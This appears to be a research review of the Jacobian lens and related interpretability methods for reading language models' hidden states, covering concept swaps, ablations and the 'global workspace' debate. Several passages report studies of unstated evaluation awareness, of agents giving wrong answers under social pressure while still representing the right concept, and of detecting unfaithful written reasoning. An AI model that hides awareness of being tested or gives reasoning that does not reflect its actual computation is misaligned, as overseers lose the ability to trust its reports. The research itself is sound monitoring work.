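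The reviewer of the Anthropic paper thinks the Jacobian lens may be better than a sparse autoencoder at picking out important concepts. The lens finds concepts the model could put into words, which may be the ones that many later computations use. A sparse autoencoder is trained only to use few features, so someone has to sort the important ones from the rest. The argument is reasonable, but it wasn't tested by the comparison on six sets of prompts, which included only the three lenses.

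### Decoders that answer in free text

Other methods use a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences. Patchscopes (2024) inserts the state into a new prompt at the position of a placeholder. In the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", for example, the state replaces the question mark, and the model continues with whatever the state represents. This needs no training, but the description may be distorted because the model has never processed a state in such a position.

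Activation oracles are language models that researchers train to answer questions about hidden states. Each training example consists of a hidden state, a question about it and the correct answer. For instance, the state might come from a prompt that asks for a boastful reply, and the question might be how the assistant will write. An oracle's answer can express relations that a list of words can't, such as who bit whom.

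The main difficulty with an oracle is knowing where its answer came from. It may recover the original prompt from the hidden state and then work out the answer itself. If it recovers "the animal that spins webs", it can output "spider" even if the model being studied hasn't computed that answer. Barez and colleagues say that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and common. Fluent answers also aren't always accurate. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, an oracle was worse at detecting unstated evaluation awareness in ordinary chats than a score built from Jacobian lens words.

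A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. One describes a hidden state in text, and the other reconstructs the state from that text. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much information the text preserves, without anyone having to write correct descriptions. But an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each statement in the text is true, because the two models can come to use wording that means something different to a person.

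### Costs and typical errors

The Jacobian lens is among the easier methods to set up, of those that need preparation. It needs no labels, and fitting it on 10 texts takes about 41,000 backward passes for a model with 4,096 coordinates. The reviewer considers a fit on 10 texts feasible even for the largest models. By contrast, *J-Space* notes that the developers of Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, describe the cost of training such collections as a barrier outside large laboratories.

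*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a version of the Jacobian lens that sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight groups and averages the Jacobian separately for each group. This should lose less information when a concept has different effects in different contexts, but it requires eight matrices per layer instead of one.

| method | preparation | typical error |
|---|---|---|
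| logit lens | none | noise before the later layers |
| tuned lens | train one map per layer on ordinary text | shows the coming output instead of the intermediate concept |
| Jacobian lens | thousands of backward passes per text | misses concepts that have no single token or whose effect depends on context |
| linear probe | label examples and train a classifier for each property | detects information the model doesn't use, or something that merely accompanies the property |
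| sparse autoencoder | store many hidden states, train a dictionary, interpret its features | splits or duplicates concepts, and changes between training runs |
| activation oracle | fine-tune a language model on states, questions and answers | gives a plausible answer that it worked out from the recovered prompt |
| natural-language autoencoder | train two language models together | adds false details to a description that still allows reconstruction |

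## Whether the model computes with the concepts the lens finds

The Jacobian lens can show "spider" at the end of the spider prompt even if no later layer uses the concept. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another while the model was running. If the model works out its answer from "spider", then replacing "spider" with "ant" should make it answer with the number of legs an ant has.

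### The coordinate swap

A swap needs two J-lens vectors: v_s for the concept that is present (the source) and v_t for its replacement (the target). It has four steps:

1. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Compute how much of each vector the hidden state h contains, c = V†h. Here V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the two strengths that best fit the state.
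3. Exchange the two entries of c. Call the result σ(c).
4. Write the difference back into the state: h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0, 1, 0) and h = (3, 1, 5). The strengths are c = (3, 1), and exchanging them gives (1, 3). The difference is (−2, 2), so the new state is (1, 3, 5). The third coordinate, which stands for everything else in the state, is still 5.

Because these two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, taking the state's dot product with each would give the same strengths. Real J-lens vectors overlap, so dot products count the shared part twice. For example, if v_s = (1, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8), the state 3v_s + v_t is (3.6, 0.8). Its dot products with v_s and v_t are 3.6 and 2.8, but the pseudoinverse gives the correct strengths, 3 and 1.

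In most of the experiments, Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position. If they changed only one position, attention could bring the original concept back from another.

### Replacing an unstated step

On the spider prompt, the swap from "spider" to "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". In a second experiment, on planning, the model was given the line "The soldier marched into the night," and finished the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. A swap from "fight" to "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The model writes "morning" before the rhyme, so the planned rhyme must have influenced its choice of that word.

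The method also changed a decision. The model saw a record of choices between A and B that ended in A, and read that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case, although the prompt mentioned both strategies. Exchanging the directions for these words between the two cases reversed the model's choice in each.

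*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic requested from outside experts, assesses these experiments in detail. One commentator, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the review discussed in the last section. He finds the experiment on choosing between A and B particularly convincing, because a model that was only predicting the next token would not need to represent "repeat" or "switch" at the full stop that ends the user's message.

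He is less sure about a swap involving two languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese character for "big", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long". The model may find the opposite in an English-like form and then translate it. Or the swap may have changed the Chinese word directly, because words with the same meaning in two languages probably have similar vectors.

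In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues took 50 factual questions, each with a known intermediate concept, and replaced that concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the correct answer for the new concept became the model's top prediction. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high, because damaging the model's processing would rarely produce the right new answer, but the swap still failed in 30% to 46% of trials.

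### Whether the swap carries the answer with it

A swap could also succeed even if the model never computes the number of legs from the animal. If the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" contains a little of the vector for "6", then swapping the animal vectors also swaps the answers.

Nanda describes a subtler version of this problem. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction and answer "Paris" without first identifying France. Replacing the vector for "France" would still change the answer, because that vector would contain the same "French" direction.

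To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the effects of the two kinds of swap in different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked only because it carried the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier at the median, as expected if the model identifies the animal before computing the number of legs.

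In a calculation with two intermediate steps, Opus 4.5 had to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers began to rise in the readout together, but they reached first place in the order the calculation requires. "21" ranked first at about 71% of the model's depth, "42" about eight percentage points later, and "49" only in the final layers.

The order of words in a readout doesn't prove that the model uses them, so the researchers also ran activation patching, which showed that each number affected the computation at about the depth where the lens displayed it. Nanda gives weight to a further check, in which concept vectors built from average differences between hidden states indicated the same layers. Those vectors don't depend on the lens, so a quirk of the lens is unlikely to explain the order.

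### One concept in many questions

If a model stores "France" in a form that many of its processes can use, swapping it for "China" should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about France's capital, language and continent. They made the same swap each time, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

They then ran 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four kinds of question and four members, which gives 12 ordered pairs to swap. The correct new answer came first in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%.

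The failures were concentrated where the source concept had been weak before the swap, as measured by the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the concept's J-lens vector. Countries had the highest similarity and the most successful swaps, while number words had the lowest similarity and swapped poorly.

This is partly because a swap changes each concept's strength by the difference between the two. Swapping strengths of 3 and 1 changes each by 2, but swapping 0.3 and 0.1 changes each by only 0.2. A weak source concept therefore leads to a weak intervention, which may also be why doubling the strength helped.

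This doesn't explain why number words are weak. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors of the words. A study of models that process both images and text makes the second possibility more plausible for concepts in general. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, represented a concept by the directions of several related tokens instead of one. Their interventions could redirect answers to multi-step questions, and the effects generally grew as they included more directions. The vector for a single token probably captures only part of a concept, so a failed swap is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

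### The part of the state that matters

A successful swap shows that changing the J-lens vectors is enough to change the answer, but other directions that encode the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens, split each one into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped the parts separately.

The researchers did this for two tasks. In the first, the model had to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" along the plain J-lens vectors made the model name rugby. To get a concept vector that didn't depend on the lens, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept, then subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 J-lens vectors accounted for only 6% to 7% of the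 variance of a typical concept vector.

The second task used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate concept. The researchers averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different things about it. This time they allowed 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance.

| what they swapped | naming a chosen item | question with an intermediate concept |
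|---|---|---|
| plain J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| remainder | 5% | 28% |
| remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The two columns use different standards for success. In the naming task, a swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's top five predictions, but in the question task the new answer had to be the top prediction.

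Changing the remainder could lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. The last row shows the results when the researchers prevented this by repeatedly resetting the concept's J-space strengths to their values from the unaltered run. In the question task, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect depended on the J-space.

The method selects J-lens vectors for their effect on the words a model produces, which makes the gap between 59% and 5% less surprising. The results on questions are more informative, because the model had to produce a different word from the one whose vector changed. Strikingly, the J-space part did as well as the plain J-lens vectors on these questions. The low variance figures add little to the argument, because the theory of Ostrow and colleagues predicts them.

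The remainder is also active. In an informal test on Llama-70B, Viswanath, a forum user, injected the parts of concept vectors inside and outside the J-space and asked the model whether it noticed anything. He reports that the model denied noticing any injection outside the J-space, even though those injections affected its processing.

### Tasks that don't depend on the J-space

A model may use the same fact through the J-space in one task and without it in another, as with the Spanish passages from the first section. Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages and swapped the name of the language for another. When the model had to name the language or infer something from it, its answer changed on nearly every trial. For example, its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.

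The swap had little effect on the model's ability to continue the passage or detect a change of language. To test detection, the researchers inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked whether the passage switched languages. If the model compared the sentence with the language name in its J-space, replacing "Spanish" with "French" should have made it answer "no", but it still answered "yes". *J-Space* interprets these results to mean that the model has two ways of accessing the same fact, one for processing text automatically and one for reporting and flexible reasoning, and that the swap disrupts only the second.

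Another experiment used text with a fixed line width. To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven such passages and three tasks: continue the text, state the length of a line, and give the first letter of that number. They also ran a swap that replaced every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties.

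In one passage, the model gave the length as 46, and the swap changed this to 65. The first letter changed from "F" to "S", as it should if "forty" becomes "sixty". But when the model only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the readout, and the swap did not move the line breaks. The count seems to enter the J-space only when a task requires the model to report or calculate with it.

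The experiments with tense and grammar fit this pattern. When the model had to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, but the lens never showed "past". When the model was instead asked when the events took place, the lens showed "past" while the model was reading the same passage.

Both main experiments have a gap. In the Spanish experiment, the researchers made changes only at the positions of the question, so the model could still use information from the unaltered passage. In the line-width experiment, they made changes at every position, but if the numbers are almost absent from the J-space, exchanging their strengths changes very little. Together the results are good evidence that these tasks don't need the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" or "forty", but weaker evidence that nothing related to those words plays a role.

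An intervention can also fail to show an effect because it is too narrow. In one test in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found no effect when they removed a single direction, but found one when they removed ten. The next section covers a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues' ablations across many ordinary tasks.

In *No Space Like J-Space*, thezvi notes that the researchers don't define "automatic" exactly, beyond processing that doesn't need the J-space, so it is trivially true that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. The substantial finding is that some information must be in the J-space for one task but not for another.

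A further experiment suggests that the model relies on the J-space more to avoid saying a word than to say it. The model read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Dehaene and Naccache report in their commentary that removing the direction for "France" in the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid the name. Removing the direction in later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

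### Attempts to repeat the swaps

Most of these results come from Anthropic's own models, which outside researchers can't examine in the same way. With two junior colleagues, Nanda tried to repeat them on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens fitted on 25 texts. The results were mixed:

- Swaps had a weak but positive effect on which item the model named from a category.
- Tests on multilingual prompts and on text with typing errors succeeded.
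- Tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed.
- On questions with an intermediate concept, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.

The last result is important because we would expect it if the model combined "French" with "capital city" directly. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which are closely related in the model. He thinks the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may have come from mistakes by his team or from the weaker model. These explanations are plausible, but his team still couldn't reproduce the experiments that showed the clearest sequence of steps in Claude.

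Nanda still considers the core claims replicated. His team also found that on ambiguous sentences, such as puns or lines of poetry without context, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence". Pushing the hidden states away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. For example, it responded to the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the nutritional value of eggs.

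The researchers chose the prompts because these tokens were prominent in them, and they call the results preliminary. Removing the tokens' directions completely had little effect, which is hard to explain if the model relies on them. Steering may also have damaged the model's processing in some other way, although the researchers discarded incoherent answers.

Wang and Reid used the same Qwen model as a baseline for two looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. They repeated eleven kinds of intervention experiment from the original research and report that moving along a token's direction changed the models' answers in the predicted, concept-specific ways. They fitted the baseline's lens on the standard 1,000 texts, so their experiments follow the original method more closely than Nanda's do.

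In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only language model. They rotated it to fit a model that also processes images and added it to the hidden states for a photo of a dog. The second model then answered "elephant", and the effect was limited to the part of the image they had changed. This is strong evidence that J-lens vectors can control outputs in models from different developers, but the experiment didn't test intermediate reasoning.

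### Whether the method guaranteed the result

Some of the findings might follow from how the researchers chose the vectors. Anthropic says it looked for representations that influence what Claude could say. We would expect changing such a representation to affect what the model says, so the results on naming a sport partly confirm that the method works as intended.

The intermediate concepts are harder to dismiss in this way. Inserting "ant" made the model write "6", and inserting "light" made it write "morning" as the word before the rhyme. A direction that only made the model more likely to write "ant" or "light" wouldn't have these effects.

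In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and injected the vector for "lightning" while it read the user's message. In most trials of this kind, the model named the injected concept when it came to describe the thought. It didn't write "lightning" earlier in its reply. The vector therefore let the model report the word later without forcing it to write the word at once.

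A related objection is that the gradients of word scores are bound to have semantic structure. Each J-lens vector starts from a row of the unembedding matrix, where related words have similar vectors. Much of the similarity between different models' J-lens vectors, described in the last section, is already present in these rows. So finding sensible groups of related words in a readout is only weak evidence about how a model reasons.

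Semantic structure could still produce some of the successful swaps, even though the swaps don't rely on the readout looking sensible. In the champagne example, the vectors for "France" and "Paris" might be similar enough for one to substitute for the other. The difference in depth is good evidence against this for the Claude models. On Qwen, swapping the answer worked better, so the objection is still open.

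The objection also applies to how widely the vectors influence the model. In a commentary for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that we should expect the lens to find vectors with large effects inside the model. Different vectors could have large effects for quite different reasons. They don't think this makes the findings trivial, since no one could have predicted from the method alone that the vectors would also serve as steps in reasoning. But it makes the vectors' wide influence weaker evidence that they all share a single mechanism.

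### The dispute over "global workspace"

Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space performs several of the functions that global workspace theory assigns to the brain's workspace, but has only some of its architecture. They use "conscious access" to mean that information is available for reasoning and report, and take no position on whether a model has experiences.

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that readers might take from the label:

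- *A privileged set.* Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, while others aren't.
- *A privileged stream.* These representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects other processes.
- *A workspace as the theory describes it.* The stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

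They find strong evidence for the set in the swaps, the experiments on instructions and the contrast with automatic tasks. For the stream, they see promising signs but no proof. For example, concepts useful for arithmetic and concepts useful for writing could reach the J-space through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other.

One of those signs is that some attention heads copy J-space vectors more strongly and faithfully, on average, than other vectors. But that average could be high even if each head copies only part of the J-space. The limit on how many J-lens vectors are active at once is also uncertain evidence for a bottleneck, because the lens misses concepts that don't have their own token. No one has yet explained how information enters the supposed workspace.

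The third claim has the least support. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of clearly separate modules. Without such modules, it isn't clear what broadcasting information to all of them would mean.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, are more favourable. They call the finding a landmark and accept the J-space as an analogue of the brain's workspace, but they want better evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The experiment with blended country names, which Anthropic's researchers added after a first draft of the commentary, provides some of that evidence.

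Their other main reservation is that the brain keeps information active through recurrent loops, whereas a transformer's layers run in one direction. They suggest that the sequence of layers might partly replace these loops, and so might the model's reading of its own output when it writes the next token. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, calls the J-space a direct example of the theory's workspace in a current model. But it adds that results from a single pass through the layers don't establish recurrence.

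The looped models allow a more direct test of whether recurrence matters. Wang and Reid found workspace-like representations in both Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and tends to rebuild the original concept on each pass, so an intervention has to continue through all remaining passes. Huginn-0125 repeats a four-layer core 16 times and carries its concepts forward through the repetitions, but an intervention works only within about two repetitions of the point where the researchers measure its effect.

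Huginn could put concepts it had computed itself into words 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts it never named a concept that the researchers had injected. Only Ouro, which was trained to produce readable output at the end of every pass, could name injected concepts. Properties that appear together in Claude can therefore appear separately in other models, which is a reason to test for each one instead of assuming that a model described as having a "workspace" has them all.

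## Whether the signals track the quality of reasoning

The successful swaps don't show that the lens can tell good reasoning from bad. Someone who hopes to use it that way might be making any of three claims:

- *Dependence.* The model reasons worse when researchers remove the signal.
- *Accuracy.* A stronger or earlier signal goes with correct answers.
- *Faithfulness.* The signal shows whether the model's written reasoning is what actually led to its answer.

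A model could need these signals to reason even if they don't track how good its reasoning is, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Removing the strongest J-lens directions

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much Sonnet 4.5 depends on J-space content by removing much of it. At every token position, across a range of layers, they removed the part of the hidden state along each of the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors. They spared the vectors for tokens among the intact model's top ten predictions at that position, to disrupt the reasoning but not the model's ability to state its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

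On two-step questions like the spider prompt, the intact model was right almost every time, and heavy ablation brought its accuracy close to zero. Predictions of ordinary text changed much less at most positions. Those that did change often depended on something the model had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those cases, the ablated model's guesses were still fluent but more generic.

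The researchers then ran fourteen tasks, with the smaller model Haiku 4.5 as a reference. Twelve of them fell into two groups:

| almost no loss, even under heavy ablation | fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | two-step questions |
| finding the odd one out | completing analogies |
| finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
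| classifying sentiment | decoding a Caesar cipher |
| judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) | summaries, translations and sonnets |

The other two tasks used the same school maths problems, from the GSM8K set. The model's performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't have to hold the steps in the J-space once it has written them down.

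### Whether the ablation only harms harder tasks more

Difficulty alone can't explain why some tasks suffer more than others. The simpler explanation, that the ablation damages the model generally and hard tasks suffer most, fits the contrast between sentiment and two-step questions. But performance on the hard exam questions barely changed, and translation suffered badly even though it is routine for a model like Sonnet.

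The form of the answer might explain more of the difference between tasks. In all five tasks where performance held up, the model could choose between a few options or copy words from the prompt, while in the seven where it fell, the model had to produce its own words. Exam questions and trivia questions both test knowledge, but only the exam questions list the possible answers. So the ablation may mainly harm the model's ability to come up with a word that isn't in the prompt. Sparing the top ten predictions doesn't rule this out, because it protects only words the model is about to write, not words it will need later.

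The maths problems are the best evidence for the researchers' explanation, because they were the same in both conditions. General damage at every token should hurt long answers more, since they give the model more chances to go wrong, but the long answers did better. However, writing out the steps also turns one hard prediction into several easy ones, so an ablation that mostly harms hard predictions would produce the same result.

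The random control is also limited, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction contains almost nothing of a given state. Removing ten random directions therefore changes the state far less than removing the ten most active J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly controlled for the size of the change in a different experiment, in which models described experiences. Ablating the J-space made the descriptions more mechanical, while other changes of the same size barely affected them. This shows that the directions matter for that kind of writing, but the experiment didn't test reasoning.

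Wang and Reid ran a narrower ablation on open models, which avoids the problem of comparing different tasks. They removed only the direction for the concept a question was about and counted how many correct answers stayed correct. Qwen 3.6 27B kept 72%, and the looped models Ouro and Huginn kept 71% and 61%. When they removed the direction for an unrelated word instead, all three models kept every correct answer. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this gap, but the size of the change might. A state probably contains very little of an unrelated word, so removing that word's direction would change the state less.

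Two-step reasoning in Claude probably depends on the J-space. It is less clear that reasoning is what distinguishes the affected tasks from the others.

There is also some evidence that J-space content is a useful format for reasoning when a model is trained to use it. *J-CoT* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base to pass J-space states forward as intermediate thoughts. The model averaged 53.9% accuracy on four sets of maths, coding and logic problems, compared with 49.5% when it couldn't read those states and 50.9% when a learned format replaced the J-space. The differences are modest, and they don't show how models reason without this training.

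### When the intermediate concept appears

The idea that timing affects accuracy is older than the Jacobian lens. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the "bridge entity", and from him to Yoko Ono. They compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. To find the bridge, they used Patchscopes, which has the model describe a hidden state in words. The table shows how often they found the bridge at the last token of the song's title, or at the equivalent position in other questions, and the average layer where it first appeared.

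| model | found, correct answers | found, wrong answers | layer, correct answers | layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The bridge appeared later for wrong answers than for right ones in four of the six models, but the gap was often small. In three models it appeared about equally often for right and wrong answers, so its presence was also a poor indicator of whether an answer was right.

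Biran and colleagues think many failures happen because the bridge appears after the layers that could have looked up the second fact. They tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to look up that fact. At least one choice of layers corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. This supports their explanation, but the percentages are generous because a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs of layers, and only one pair had to produce the correct answer.

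They also report that information tends to leave the bridge's position earlier when the answer is wrong, perhaps before the bridge is ready. This comparison is weaker because they used different criteria. For correct answers, blocking the flow of information counted only if it made the answer wrong, while for wrong answers any change in the text counted.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests the timing more directly by inserting the correct bridge into the hidden state at different layers. It found that the second step starts reading the bridge in the middle layers and doesn't use one inserted too late. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the second step had finished reading by layer 24.

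### Predicting correct answers from hidden states

No published study seems to have tested directly whether a stronger J-lens readout of the intermediate concept is associated with a correct answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept's strength predicts whether a swap will succeed, but this doesn't establish whether it also predicts a correct answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied the lens to written addition in Olmo-3-7B. It examined only 30 cases of carrying a digit, which the researchers selected as strong examples, so it can't show how readouts differ between right and wrong sums in general.

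Such a test would first need a good measure of strength. *Gathered, Not Admitted* shows that a common choice, the fraction of the vocabulary that a concept outranks, barely separates words near the top. Rank 1 and rank 25 differ by only 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study therefore also uses the negative logarithm of the rank, which is 0 for rank 1, about −1.4 for rank 25 and −3 for rank 1,000.

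The test would also have to control for difficulty, because an easy question may produce both a clear readout and a correct answer even if neither affects the other. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, a study of written reasoning. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 answers from 15 models for behaviours such as self-correction, then compared the accuracy of answers with and without each behaviour. As a further check, they generated eight answers to each of 250 maths problems with Qwen3-4B and compared answers to the same problem.

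Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was among the best predictors of a correct answer. Answers with such confidence were correct more often than other answers to the same problem, by 31 percentage points in the version of the model trained to reason at length and 52 points in the ordinary version. Expressions of uncertainty had little or no relation to accuracy in the reasoning-trained version and predicted slightly lower accuracy in the ordinary one. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer when labelling, which may have made it more likely to label a wrong answer overconfident.

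Nyandwi and colleagues also trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B's hidden states and could detect several of these behaviours better than chance. The behaviours that were easier to detect tended to be the ones associated with correct answers. This links hidden states to accuracy only indirectly, because the probes were trained on labels that GPT-4o had assigned from the text.

A more direct approach uses attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features influence one another on a single prompt. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2026) detect errors in written reasoning from the structure of these graphs. Signals inside a model may therefore help predict mistakes, but nobody has shown this for the strength of a J-lens readout.

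### Why the concept and the answer can come apart

A model can represent the right concept and still answer wrongly because later layers can't use it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* studied models taught new facts by fine-tuning or knowledge editing. When a question required them to combine such a fact with another, 25% to 56% of their wrong answers were the intermediate answer linking the two facts. For example, a model asked for a head of state answered "Japan". Fine-tuning had stored the country in a form suited to stating it as an answer, not in the form the second step uses. A lens that detects what the model is disposed to say could easily show "Japan" in such a case.

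The context can also suppress a concept the model has computed, as when Minerva-7B's answers followed false assumptions. In layers between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, Davide and Collovà found the suppressed word on 25 prompts with the Jacobian lens and on 21 with the logit lens.

A model can also get the right answer without the intermediate concept. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens to follow a model through training. At an early stage, the final answer to two-step questions became likely before the intermediate concept had clearly formed, because the model had memorised the answers. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude similar shortcuts by dropping questions that the model could answer with half the information missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

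A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong concept. If it mistook the web-spinning animal for a scorpion, it would still answer "8", because scorpions have eight legs too.

### Agents that yield to a majority

*Silent Dissent* examines a case where a model represents the right concept but gives a wrong answer under social pressure. An AI agent first completes a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Several scripted agents then all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the first agent answers again. Nobody mentions Spain, the bridge concept that links the Sagrada Familia to Madrid. The researchers looked for it in the hidden state just before the second answer.

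The researchers measured how much more often the bridge appeared among the lens's top 100 words than an unrelated entity of the same kind did. If the bridge was there 90% of the time and the unrelated entity 5% of the time, the score was 0.85. The table gives the results for agents that gave in to three other agents. In a follow-up, the researchers also hid the agent's first answer so that it couldn't infer the bridge from that answer.

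| model | agents that gave in | Jacobian lens | logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The researchers fixed their hypotheses, layers and measures before collecting the test data, which makes the results more credible. With the first answer hidden, agents in all four models still represented the bridge while stating the majority's answer. But the signal was so faint that a person reading a short list of words would usually have missed it. When the researchers counted only the top ten words, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 for the other three models.

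The advantage over the logit lens also depends on the cut-off at 100 words. When the researchers compared ranks without a cut-off, the logit lens did about as well in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma.

To see whether the bridge could still affect the answer, they added its J-lens direction to the hidden states of agents that had given in. At the best strength, which they chose after seeing the results, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. For the larger Qwen model, the margins of error for the two bridges touch. Adding the direction had almost no effect in Gemma or Llama.

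These results don't show that the agents privately believed their original answer. On average, agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the majority's answer, and representing Spain may only mean that the model had processed the question.

A missing signal is even weaker evidence about an agent's reasoning. When the researchers ordered agents to state a particular answer whatever they believed, the score for the original bridge fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other models. An agent that has been told what to say may not work out the bridge at all, so a low score doesn't mean the agent has changed its mind.

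The study also tested whether the lens could give more accurate answers than the agents did. Three copies of each model debated up to 400 questions, and the researchers took each agent's "latent vote" to be the candidate answer that the lens ranked highest. After one round of debate, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate as the most common latent vote in every model. For Qwen3.5-4B, the stated answer was right 76% of the time and the latent vote 71%. In later rounds, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers dropped to 30% and then rose to 44%, while that of its latent votes stayed between 66% and 69%. The researchers couldn't explain the drop. Most of the agents that changed a correct answer switched to one that no other agent had given.

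### Detecting unfaithful written reasoning

The agents in *Silent Dissent* didn't write out any reasoning. Wang and colleagues used the lens to check reasoning that models did write. Their method, VERITAS, has four steps:

1. Feed a question and its written reasoning through a model, and record the hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses.
2. Take pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question, and compute the average difference between their hidden states at each layer and each fifth of the text.
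3. Find the words whose J-lens vectors point most nearly in the direction of each difference. For faithful reasoning, these include "text", "provided" and "assess".
4. Measure how strongly new reasoning matches these words and how the match changes across layers and through the text. Train a simple classifier on the results.

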